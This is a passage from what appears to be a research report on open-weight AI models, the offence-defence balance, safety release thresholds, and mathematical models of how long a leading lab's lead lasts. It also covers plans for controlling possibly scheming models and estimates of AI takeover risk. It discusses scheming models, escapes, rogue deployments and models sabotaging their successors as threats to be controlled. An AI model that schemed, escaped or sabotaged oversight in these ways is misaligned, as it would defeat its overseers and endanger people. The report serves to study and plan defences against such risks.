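| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.2 |
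| 90% | 10% | 16.2 |

If AI improves the attacker and the defender equally, the defender's position gets worse and then much better. The later improvement is less certain than in the arithmetic, because real software keeps changing and each change can add new flaws. The most worrying case is the last row, where the attacker has improved and the defender hasn't.

Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations are in that row. Google has already used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database program and get it fixed before release, but other companies run old software with few security staff. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Such companies have got away with weak security because skilled attackers are scarce and mostly have better targets. Cheap AI labour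 removes that scarcity, and Murphy and Stone expect many of these firms to spend more on defence only after an attack has hurt them.

For Shlegeris's argument, this means that a lab's controlled model could be far better than any open one and still leave most targets exposed, because it can find a flaw and write the fix, but somebody else has to install it. Attackers can use AI tools without waiting for a standard way to check their quality, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of one makes defenders slow to adopt them where reliability is essential.

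According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), early polling of experts suggests that the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. But the poll measures opinion, and the situation is changing. Besides fixing flaws, defenders can divide their networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything, and they can detect and remove intruders.

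Engineered disease is a harder test, because people can't be restored from a backup as computers can. Another of Dickson's essays, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models* (2025), led to an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the best AI models become superintelligent within about three years, and the characters are terrified of losing control of them. Dickson asked why a rogue AI with the abilities of the best 2027 model would be so frightening in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028, when anyone might be able to download an equally capable one.

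Kokotajlo answered that an "army of superintelligences" would exist by then. He said it would probably discover terrorists building a weapon with last year's open model, and would know how to limit the damage if it didn't. He said several times he wasn't confident of this.

Some dangers depend on how capable an AI is relative to others. An AI trying to seize power is less dangerous when stronger AIs oppose it. But a pathogen doesn't have to compete with anyone, so it kills as many people as it would have a year earlier, unless someone has put defences in place by then.

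Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest will be able to fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps. He is probably right that a world with such AIs could afford this. But the filters have to be in place before a pathogen arrives, and being able to install them quickly doesn't mean that anyone will order it.

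Dickson's main complaint is also about timing. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), he writes that the answer he hears most often is that stronger closed models will neutralise any threat from open ones. He replies that models can already help with dangerous biology to some extent, while the superintelligences meant to provide that defence don't exist yet. He adds that finding every terrorist who uses an open model would require surveillance of almost everyone, which no country could impose on the rest of the world alone and few AI leaders are willing to defend in public.

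Control takes time and money, and in a dangerous moment a careful developer might want to slow down altogether. Dickson's reply to *AI 2027* points out that a slowdown in the leading labs may reduce the risk of losing control inside them while increasing the risk from open models, since people must wait longer for strong defensive AI. If a lab's lead is what protects everyone else, giving up some of it for safety reduces that protection. Doing so can still be justified, because a lab that keeps its lead by building a powerful model it can't control hasn't protected anyone.

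### Six months of warning

In the essay that described the open letter, Alexander gives a more relaxed version of the frontier-only view. He writes that the closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones and will probably stay there. If the companies align their models, those models will have six months to warn people about the dangers of open ones, prepare for them and plan a strategy. Even after that, he expects the offence-defence balance to "lean in our favor", but he doesn't argue for this.

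Alexander says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, and his six months apply to a scenario in which the companies have learned how. A lab that has only controlled its models would gain less from that time, because a scheming model might give bad advice about the danger. The lab would still get some defensive work that people could check.

Alexander also says AI has turned out less frightening than he feared in 2016, when OpenAI planned to publish its work openly. He had imagined AI would be a clever algorithm that let anyone who had it run a leading lab. Training now takes so much computing power that people with open weights "can use it but not improve upon it".

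Open-weight models can be improved after release. People fine-tune them all the time, and AI systems have started doing it too. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can improve an open-weight model. Import AI (2026) reports that Locus, a research agent from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7% on it, ahead of every agent built on a leading model, and beat the human baseline when given a huge amount of computing power.

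Alexander's claim is more plausible in a weaker form, in which holders of open weights can improve their models but can't overtake the leading labs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes three ways developers can compensate for having little computing power. They can copy the leaders' innovations, train on the outputs of the leaders' models, or invent better methods faster than the leaders do. Only the last gives them a chance of getting ahead, although catching up makes it easier to overtake later. This is reassuring about a race for power, but it has little bearing on harms that developers can cause without being ahead.

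### Small accidents as warnings

Most of Alexander's essay is about misuse, and for misuse he is willing to wait until something goes wrong. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them, citing the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face incident. He predicts that early disasters, which he calls foreshocks, will make governments panic and ban open weights. He expects criminals with open models to hack companies and do some billions of dollars of damage, which will lead to a ban long before the internet collapses. He expects the same of bioterrorism, because an AI that makes attacks twice as effective will come before one that makes them a thousand times more effective, and an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one would be enough to cause a ban.

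The best objection, which he raises himself, is that attempts at bioterrorism are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may try anything in the short interval between the small improvement and the enormous one. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will alarm people enough. That seems plausible for hacking, but relying on it for biology is a gamble because the first serious attempt could be the catastrophe.

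Others go further and see a steady flow of open models, trailing the best ones by a short distance, as a useful early warning. They argue that thousands of users, some of them malicious, will try things that a lab's testers never would, so the public learns what a model of that ability can do while the damage is still limited. A closed model may get much more capable before anyone outside discovers that it is dangerous, and may have done no harm so far only because nobody has given it a sufficiently bad instruction.

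Accidents with open models could teach people about more capable ones, but only if the lag is right. Open models have to be far enough behind that their accidents come before a catastrophe, yet close enough that those accidents are informative about the models that matter. The accidents also have to be relevant. If a criminal uses a model to hack a hospital, that shows the model is good at hacking and follows harmful instructions, but not whether a more capable model would scheme against the company that built it.

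Alexander doesn't think anyone should wait for a warning about AI takeover. A superintelligent AI that planned to take over would avoid alarming people until it was ready, and the research needed to stop it could take years. So even someone who is willing to learn about misuse from accidents has a reason to want control inside labs, where a scheming model could do the most harm and would be least likely to reveal its plans.

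A ban imposed after a smaller early incident comes too late to contain the model that caused it, because nobody can recall the weights and the people who have them can go on improving them.

### Abilities that appear after release

Vladimir Nesov made this problem precise in September 2024, in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*. Developers first pretrain a model, which takes most of the computing power and teaches it to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. OpenAI had just released o1, and Nesov took it as evidence that a model no bigger than GPT-4 could learn to reason through long problems with the right post-training. Llama-3-405B, an open-weight model from Meta at about GPT-4's level, looked harmless, but nobody knew what it could do with that post-training because it had never received it.

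In the scenario that worried Nesov, a company tests a model, finds it weak and publishes the weights. Outside evaluators also find it weak, because they don't know how to apply a new training method either. A few months later the method is public and cheap, and with it the model crosses thresholds that would have prevented its release.

Part of this soon happened. Replying to Dickson's essay in 2025, Nesov noted that anyone could now turn Llama-3-405B into a reasoning model very cheaply by fine-tuning it on about a thousand worked solutions. Meta had released the model in July 2024, and the solutions were published in February 2025. Nothing terrible followed, and better open reasoning models were available by then, so the example is evidence that released weights can later be made more capable, but not that this is dangerous.

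Other evidence suggests that drawing out an ability can take very little training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen numbers, out of the billions in a model, can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. Such a small change could hardly teach the model the whole skill from nothing. A reader of Dickson's essay on *AI 2027* gave the example of DeepScaleR, a tiny model that became competitive with leading models at high-school mathematics after about $4,500 of fine-tuning but stayed hopeless at almost everything else.

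The same thing happens with abilities that a developer has tried to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over what a model can do, which makes an ability seem gone. A little further training on a related task brings it back.

But a small model has learned less than a large one, and no post-training will make it equal to a model with a hundred times the pretraining. Participants in the discussion below Nesov's essay thought that a shortage of computing power would keep most people from pretraining the next generation of models. The size of the problem therefore depends on where new abilities come from. Old weights won't acquire a dangerous ability that needs more pretraining than any released model has had, but if the ability comes from a new way of training or using existing models, they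 may acquire it as soon as the method gets out.

This weakens the frontier-only view in a way that Dickson's four objections don't cover. Even if the lab sees the danger first, reports it honestly and convinces everyone, and all releases stop the next day, the models released in earlier years will still be on people's computers. If the dangerous ability of the lab's model came from post-training, others could use the same method on those older models, so stopping new releases only helps while the lab can keep the method secret.

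### What this does to safety thresholds

AI companies usually decide whether to release a model by comparing its capabilities with a threshold, and they may publish the weights if tests show that it can't yet do some dangerous thing. A test on the day of release estimates the most that anyone can get out of the weights using the methods known that day. For a closed model this can be enough, because the company can repeat the test next year and withdraw the model if new methods have raised its capabilities above the threshold. An open model's capabilities must stay below the threshold for as long as people have the weights, and the company has to decide before it knows what the later methods will be.

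Some developers try to allow for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to test models with the tools an attacker could find in "the current ecosystem". The company also says it takes account of AI automating AI research, which might improve models in unexpected ways. Testing with current tools is better than testing the model as shipped, but it doesn't cover the better tools that will replace them.

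Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security, then compared the result with existing models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concludes that the release added little risk. It also acknowledges that more pretraining, for instance on the documents about dangerous weapons that OpenAI had filtered out, might have made the model more dangerous than the test suggested. The test was a serious attempt to measure the worst that people could do with the weights in 2025, but it can't measure what they could do with them in later years.

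Comparing new models with existing ones also has a problem, which the OpenAI paper acknowledges. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable, yet fifteen releases that each add 5% would double the risk. The paper therefore recommends looking at the total risk as well as the increase.

The obvious remedy is to leave a margin by not releasing any model near the threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious triggers for open models, because a developer can't add safeguards later. They are surely right that open models call for more caution. But the size of the margin is hard to choose, because it should equal the largest gain that anyone will ever get from the weights.

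In reply to Dickson, Nesov proposed judging an open model by the computing power used to train it and by its perplexity, neither of which changes after the developer publishes the weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means that it has learned more. Both measures are crude, because they can't distinguish a model that knows a lot about viruses from one that knows a lot about poetry. Another participant doubted that policymakers would ever accept perplexity, and pointed out that a limit on training compute might already be too late for Llama 3.

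A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous ability in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues propose filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the subject instead of reviving what it already knew. This suits specialised knowledge, such as how to handle particular pathogens, although a determined group could collect the missing documents and train on them. Filtering is much less useful against loss of control, because the abilities that would let a model escape supervision or run a long operation by itself are mostly general, such as planning, programming and understanding people, and customers want the model for those same abilities.

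## Mathematical models of what a lead is worth

Most of the disagreements so far are about time. Lab-level control has to hold until defenders are ready, or until the controlled models have done enough safety work. Whether it can hold that long depends on how soon other people get a comparable model. A few researchers have put these relationships into equations. Nobody knows the inputs well enough to forecast with them, but the equations are useful for checking arguments. For example, a longer delay improves defenders' chances, but often by much less than one would expect.

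### Whom a delay holds back

Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* In this setup, a lab has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state hacking service or an organised criminal group, look for a substitute. They may steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign company to release something as good. Defenders also look for a substitute, usually with less money and fewer options.

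Adversaries and defenders each get their substitute at a random time, at constant rates of λ_S and λ_D per year. Because the rates are constant, a group that has waited a year is no more likely to succeed in the next month than one that has just started. The average wait is 1/λ, so Commey's illustrative values of λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70 give average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

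Proposition 1 compares how long each group has the capability while the lab withholds its model. Later years count for less, at a discount rate ρ, so the total for a group with rate λ is

λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ)).

Discounted time with the capability increases with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more of it than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With the values above and ρ = 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

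Restrictions sometimes get in defenders' way. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the recorded attack commands because their safeguards treated them as offensive. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, and Commey doesn't use it to set the rates.

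The lab should not release its model merely because λ_S exceeds λ_D, since Proposition 1 compares access and leaves out what each group does with it. Withholding may still delay a dangerous adversary by a year, and that year may be worth more than the one defenders lose. Release is also irreversible, and it helps opportunists, who would never look for a substitute and so gain almost the full value of the model.

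Under Proposition 2, releasing a model rather than withholding it adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) to a group's expected capability at time *t*, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. If the model is equally useful to both groups, the group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more. But adversaries who find substitutes faster than defenders can still gain more if the model is useful enough to them. For example, if λ_S = 2 for adversaries and λ_D = 0.5 for defenders, and *q* is 5 for adversaries and 1 for defenders, then after a year release has added 0.68 to the adversaries' capability and 0.61 to the defenders'.

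Commey ranks four release policies by weighing the benefits of wide access against the harm from opportunistic misuse and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. Commey computed the best policy for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing the weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, giving chosen defenders early access before a public release in 31.3%, keeping the model on the lab's own servers in 18.3%, and publishing the weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8%.

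These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities. Keeping the model on the lab's servers won in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones. The comparisons within the main scan are more informative. There, keeping the model on the lab's servers won in 25.3% of the quarter of cases where adversaries were slowest relative to defenders, and in 12.9% of the quarter where they were fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more, moving the same figure from 2.5% to 38.2%. So the speed of substitution doesn't decide the result, even though Commey's model is built around it.

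Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for the model, perhaps through theft. Withholding the model no longer changes what that state can do, so the comparison is only between the misuse and irreversible loss that withholding prevents and the help that defenders go without. Braun makes a similar argument about stolen weights, but Commey's argument is about withholding a model, which a lab can do without controlling it.

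### From misuse to misaligned models

Commey's model is a model of misuse, in which harm comes from people with bad intentions and a copy in a defender's hands does only good. It would need several changes to describe misaligned AI that people run without control.

The most basic change is that, if the AI is a schemer, a well-meaning company that runs it without monitors has an uncontrolled copy, just as a criminal does. Whether adversaries are faster than defenders then matters less, and how soon anyone runs the model carelessly matters more. This can happen quickly because independent rates add up. If each of 20 groups would take ten years on average to get such a model, the first would get one after six months on average.

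The calculation should also include the risk from the lab's own copies. Commey includes a possible loss from keeping a model in-house, for causes such as a break-in at the provider or political capture, but sets it to zero in the basic version. A rogue deployment in the company's datacentre would be another cause. As Commey raised this loss across the range tested, the share of cases in which it was best to keep the model in-house fell from 25.8% to 12.7%. Lab-level control keeps the loss small, so withholding a possibly misaligned model makes much more sense for a lab that can control it.

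In the model, a group either has access to an adequate substitute or doesn't. This simplification is fair for a harm that one copy can cause, but poor for an AI trying to gain power, because a rogue copy running on ten machines is a very different threat from one running on a quarter of a company's datacentre. A version of the model for loss of control would have to include how much computing power each side has.

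The discount rate would also need to be reconsidered. At ρ = 0.35, a harm counts about 30% less if it happens a year later, so delay has value even if nobody uses the time. That is defensible for ordinary cybercrime, where a year with fewer attacks is a real gain. But postponing human extinction by a year is worth very little compared with preventing it, so nearly all the value of the delay would have to come from what people did with the time.

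### The chance of being ready in time

The most transferable part of Commey's work is a formula for the preparation window. Suppose a lab gives chosen defenders early access to a dangerous model and schedules its public release for a time τ later. Early access protects nobody until the defenders have used the model to build and install a defense, which they do at a random time with rate μ. They get a real head start only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

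The chance that they finish around time *t* is proportional to μ × e^(−μ*t*), and the chance that adversaries still have nothing by then is e^(−λ_S × *t*). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times from zero to τ gives Proposition 5:

probability of a head start = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S) × τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat adversaries when there is no deadline, and the term in brackets accounts for the deadline. With μ = 2, defenders take six months on average. The table compares adversaries who need a little over a year on average (λ_S = 0.95) with adversaries who need four months (λ_S = 3).

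| Average time defenders need | Public release after | Chance of a head start, λ_S = 0.95 | Chance of a head start, λ_S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 6 months | 52% | 37% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 12 months | 64% | 40% |
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 6 months | 74% | 55% |

Doubling the window helps much less than doubling the defenders' speed. Against the faster adversary, six extra months of secrecy add only three percentage points to the defenders' chance of success, because that adversary has usually found a substitute by then. With μ = 2, even an unlimited window gives the defenders at most a 68% chance against the slower adversary and 40% against the faster one. Commey gives a harsher example in which defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. The defenders then succeed 11% of the time with a one-year window, and no window raises their chance above one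 in nine.

The formula also implies a limit on what security can achieve. An adversary's rate is the sum of the rates for its routes, and guarding the weights closes only some of them. Suppose theft contributes 0.5 to a total of 3 and rival models contribute the other 2.5. Perfect security then raises the chance of a head start within six months from 37% to just under 40%. Security would help more if rivals were far behind, because theft would then be the main route.

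A constant rate suits theft, which might succeed on any day, better than it suits an ordinary rival, since a company four months behind is unlikely to catch up next week. If adversaries got their substitute after exactly four months, instead of four months on average, defenders with μ = 2 would be ready in time 49% of the time, not 37%. So the formula probably slightly understates defenders' chances where the main threat is rivals catching up.

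The formula is too optimistic in another way, because it treats deployment as a single event. In practice, defenders finish at different times, some never finish, and some fixes don't work. The formula also ignores the chance that a chosen defender leaks the model.

Lab-level control can improve the odds by changing two of the inputs. Preventing escapes keeps λ_S down, because an escape is one more way for outsiders to get the model. And if control gets honest work out of a model that nobody fully trusts, the lab can use that model to write and test fixes, which raises μ. The table suggests the second effect could be larger, provided people can check and install the fixes as quickly as the model writes them.

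### Spending a lead

A lab that is ahead can also use its lead to go more slowly and carefully. Suppose, in an example that isn't from these papers, that the leader is *L* months ahead, control slows its progress by a fraction *s*, and followers keep their pace. The leader then loses *s* months of its lead every month, so the lead lasts *L*/*s* months. A four-month lead lasts 16 months if control slows the leader by 25%, eight months at 50%, and four months if the leader stops completely. The leader can choose how quickly to use up its lead, but in each case it gives up four months of progress in total.

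The 16 months are how long the lab stays ahead, but followers match its current model in four months whatever the lab does next. If that model is already dangerous, the preparation window is four months, and slowing down doesn't lengthen it.

Slowing down can even shorten the time during which only the lab has a dangerous ability, if no one has reached that ability yet. If the ability is six months of progress away, a lab at full speed gets there in month 6 and its followers in month 10, which gives the lab four months alone with it. If control slows the lab by 25% but doesn't slow its followers, the lab gets there in month 8 and has only two months. The slower lab has longer to prepare before the dangerous model exists, but less time to study it and use it for defence before others catch up. Which is better depends on whether the lab could have controlled the model, because two extra months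 with it wouldn't help if it took over the company.

A laboratory may also get more done in a month of lead than it used to. If AI researchers ran at 15 times human speed, as Shlegeris asked people to imagine, each copy could do five years of thinking in four months. The gain would be smaller in practice, because experiments have to wait for computing power and people have to check the results. The followers may also have fast AI researchers.

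Theft sets *L* to zero. If the thief then progressed at the lab's original pace, a lab that accepted a 25% slowdown would be three months behind after a year. A thief with fewer chips would probably progress more slowly, so the lab might still have some advantage in the next generation of models.

A leader that slows down keeps its lead much longer if followers progress by copying it. A company that gets all its progress from the leader's outputs and published ideas slows down when the leader does, so the lead never runs out. Most followers presumably depend on copying for only part of their progress. If that part is half, a leader that slows down by 25% uses up a four-month lead in 32 months, compared with 16 if followers copied nothing. Nobody has measured this share well, and it may fall once a follower has no leader to copy.

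Competitors can also agree to slow down together. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity to set a common limit, which each lab would commit not to pass until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If every lab near the front did so, none of them would lose its lead over the others, and the group would lose ground only to companies outside it. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written for Anthropic, points out that this measure covers pretraining but misses what models gain from reinforcement learning afterwards. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still pull ahead.

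### How leaders stay ahead while followers catch up

All of this takes the lead as given. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) is the classic account of where a lead comes from, and people still use its basic argument.

Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper because chips and training methods keep improving. Training a program to recognise the pictures in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021. Pilz and his co-authors distinguish two consequences. More people can afford any given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. Because both happen at once, the big spenders reach each new ability first and have better models by the time smaller spenders reach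 it.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves, then relax all three assumptions. The gap widens because leaders have increased their spending much faster than others and keep their best methods secret. Published or stolen weights let a follower skip the cost of training. The gap also narrows when there is a ceiling on how useful a better model can be, because the leader can't improve beyond it. This matters for weapons because, they note, if a somewhat weaker model is good enough to design a toxic agent, even a very capable one may not easily find the cure.

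They call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period", which is close to what this report calls the preparation window. They also briefly discuss misaligned models. A model that is hard to control is hard to use for defence, and leaders who put safety ahead of capability may see their lead shrink. Even if the leaders recognise that a model is uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, building one keeps getting cheaper until someone less careful eventually builds one. On this account, lab-level control offers only temporary protection, but it covers the period when the few people able to build such a model also have the most computing power to give it.

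The 2023 paper has no numbers for how long that period lasts. A widely used estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to measure how much capability increases with computing power when the method stays the same. Capability rose by about 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of the computing power rose by one. Among the best models, better methods and data added a further 0.297 points a year. That is worth as much as multiplying computing power by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold every year.

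A follower with *R* times less computing power than the leader therefore needs ln *R* / ln 6 years to match it. That is about 15 months for a tenfold disadvantage and about two and a half years for a hundredfold one. Suppose that a leader can spend 1,000 units of computing power on a model, a second company 100 and a hobbyist one, and that the leader has just reached a dangerous ability. The second company reaches it about 15 months later, and the hobbyist a little under four years later. By then the leader has used its 1,000 units to train a model that would have needed a million units when the ability first appeared. Whether that model can protect anyone from the hobbyist depends on the offence-defence balance.

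The estimate can also be used to compare, roughly, how much different kinds of control tax shorten a lead. If a lab with ten times its follower's computing power diverted a fifth of its training compute to monitoring, its lead would fall from about 15 months to 14. That loss happens once, whereas a control measure that slows research shortens the lead every month. A lab that wants to stay ahead should therefore prefer measures that use computing power to measures that slow its researchers.

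### Why followers arrive sooner

Fifteen months is much longer than measured lags, such as the four to seven months the UK AI Security Institute found for leading open-weight models in computer security. If the estimate of sixfold a year were right, a lag that short would mean followers had between a third and just over half of the leaders' computing power. So either their disadvantage in computing power is smaller than tenfold, or they catch up faster than the estimate implies.

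There is good reason to think they catch up faster. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data to isolate the effect of the final training run, and their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025, measures catching up directly by tracking the least computing power anyone has used to reach each level of capability. Between 2023 and 2025 that amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a researcher who worked on several earlier estimates, guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

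| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time to make up a tenfold disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9× | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 7 months |

The higher figures are uncertain. At one level of capability, MIRI's method gives an implausible fall of 30,000-fold a year, and a critic in the discussion argued that the results depend too much on choices that shouldn't matter. Developers may also tune later models to do well on the benchmarks, and many recent models replace some training with extra computation each time they are used, which makes them more expensive to run. However, the critic agreed that the older figure of threefold a year is too low for followers, and ended up with a forecast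 similar to MIRI's.

Followers are faster partly because they know the leader's result is possible, often know roughly how to reach it, and can train on data from the leader's model. This last method, distillation, can save a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computing power. Such savings depend on having a leader to copy, so a fast catch-up rate is a poor guide to how fast followers would move if the leader slowed down.

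But even sixtyfold a year gives seven months for a tenfold disadvantage, which is only the top of the measured range. The disadvantage may be smaller than people assume. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that outsiders often overestimate the computing power behind its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. A well-funded follower can afford a training run of that size, but may not be able to afford all the experiments through which Anthropic learned to use so little computing power.

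Efficiency also differs a great deal between companies, contrary to the simple version of the diffusion model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released up to March 2025. Computing power explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Among the rest, methods mattered much more, and some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as small developers did. A follower with unusually good methods can therefore be closer to the leader than one would expect from its computing power, and a follower with poor methods may never get close. The results for the best models may already be out of date, given what McCandlish said about 2026.

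Part of the difference comes from when people start counting. Most comparisons start when a closed model goes on sale, but the danger inside the lab starts when the model first runs there. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's published data include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. A lab with unreleased models has a longer lead than the public figures show. This is mixed news for control, because during the extra months the lab is also running its most capable model with few outsiders able to check on it.

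*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few innovations that work better with more computing power. By Epoch AI's account of the experiments, replacing an older design with a modern one cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6 in small training runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. Followers with less computing power would then gain less from the same ideas and should lag longer than a single yearly rate implies, which makes the short lags more puzzling. But the experiments were tiny by current standards and left out improvements in data, which may be where followers gain most.

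All these rates describe the past, and 2026 may have been different. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the perplexity of OpenAI's models, on a logarithmic scale, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it gained the benefits of two years of ordinary research at once. In that case the jump won't repeat, and followers who never had OpenAI's problem may not be as far behind as they appear. If the faster pace continues and the methods stay secret, leads will grow, and labs will have more time to work on control. If the methods get out, followers will make the same jump with the chips they already have, and a lead that looked like a year could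 disappear in the time it takes to train one model.

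## Plans and scenarios that depend on a lead

The arithmetic shows how fast a leading company would use up its lead, but not when it should start using it. People have tried to answer that by writing plans for using a given amount of time, and scenarios that follow one imagined future month by month. Both are structured expert judgement, meaning informed opinions set out in enough detail for others to check whether the parts are consistent with each other.

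In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) give their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and comments from more than 100 readers. Writing a scenario forces people to fill gaps that a general recommendation can leave open, such as what rivals do during a six-month pause. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, argues that a plan is more likely to contain hidden contradictions if nobody has ever worked through it concretely.

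A scenario can't establish how likely anything is. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, because each detail also has to come true. If the writers assume that rivals are six months behind, the story describes what might follow from that gap but provides no evidence that the gap is six months. The writers are also a small group. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* worked on its 2026 successor, and so did Ryan Greenblatt, who had published his own set of plans in between. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people working independently would be.

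### Five plans, from ten years to none

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks five plans by how much political will they need. More political will allows more time for safety work and, by his estimate, lowers the risk of AI takeover, in which AIs seize power from people. The plans differ in where that time comes from, so a theft of the weights midway would affect them differently.

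Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which gives researchers about ten years. Lab-level control would have to work at every participating developer for much of that time. If one participant stole model weights from another, the damage would be limited as long as the agreement still restricted what both could build and run. A thief outside the agreement with enough hidden chips to race ahead would be the serious danger.

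Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for concentrated safety work. Control would keep the leading project's models usable in the meantime. If a rival state stole the weights, much of the lead would disappear in a day, although the rival would still need chips to make full use of the weights. A government could at least retaliate or negotiate, which a company can't do on its own.

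In Plan C, the leading company acts alone and uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. It then hands control of further AI development to its AIs, quickly and perhaps rather crudely. During those months, lab-level control has to get honest research out of the models and stop them from sabotaging their successors. A theft two months into a planned nine-month pause could force the company to choose between ending the pause and letting the thief overtake it.

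Plan D assumes that the company's leaders give safety little support. A small internal team with limited computing power tries to get some useful research from the models and prepare a handover that has a chance of being safe. The plan has no long pause that a theft could cut short, but a theft would give managers another reason to refuse the control tax. In Plan E, hardly anyone is making an effort, so the main task is to create political will, and a theft would have hardly any control to undermine.

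Theft would do the most damage to Plans B and C, because their time all comes from being ahead. Plan A depends more on whether the agreement holds, and Plans D and E have little time that theft could take away.

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45% and describes the plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. These are one person's tentative guesses. A world that could agree on Plan A would probably also be more careful in other ways, so the gap between 45% and 7% can't be attributed to ten extra years alone. Greenblatt nonetheless concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

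### When to stop

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which Plan A succeeds. It comes with an alignment roadmap that Greenblatt and Larsen wrote for Plan C, which has much less lead time than Plan A. They call the roadmap a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead and that its leaders will accept a slowdown of several months. Even if the company follows their advice, they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

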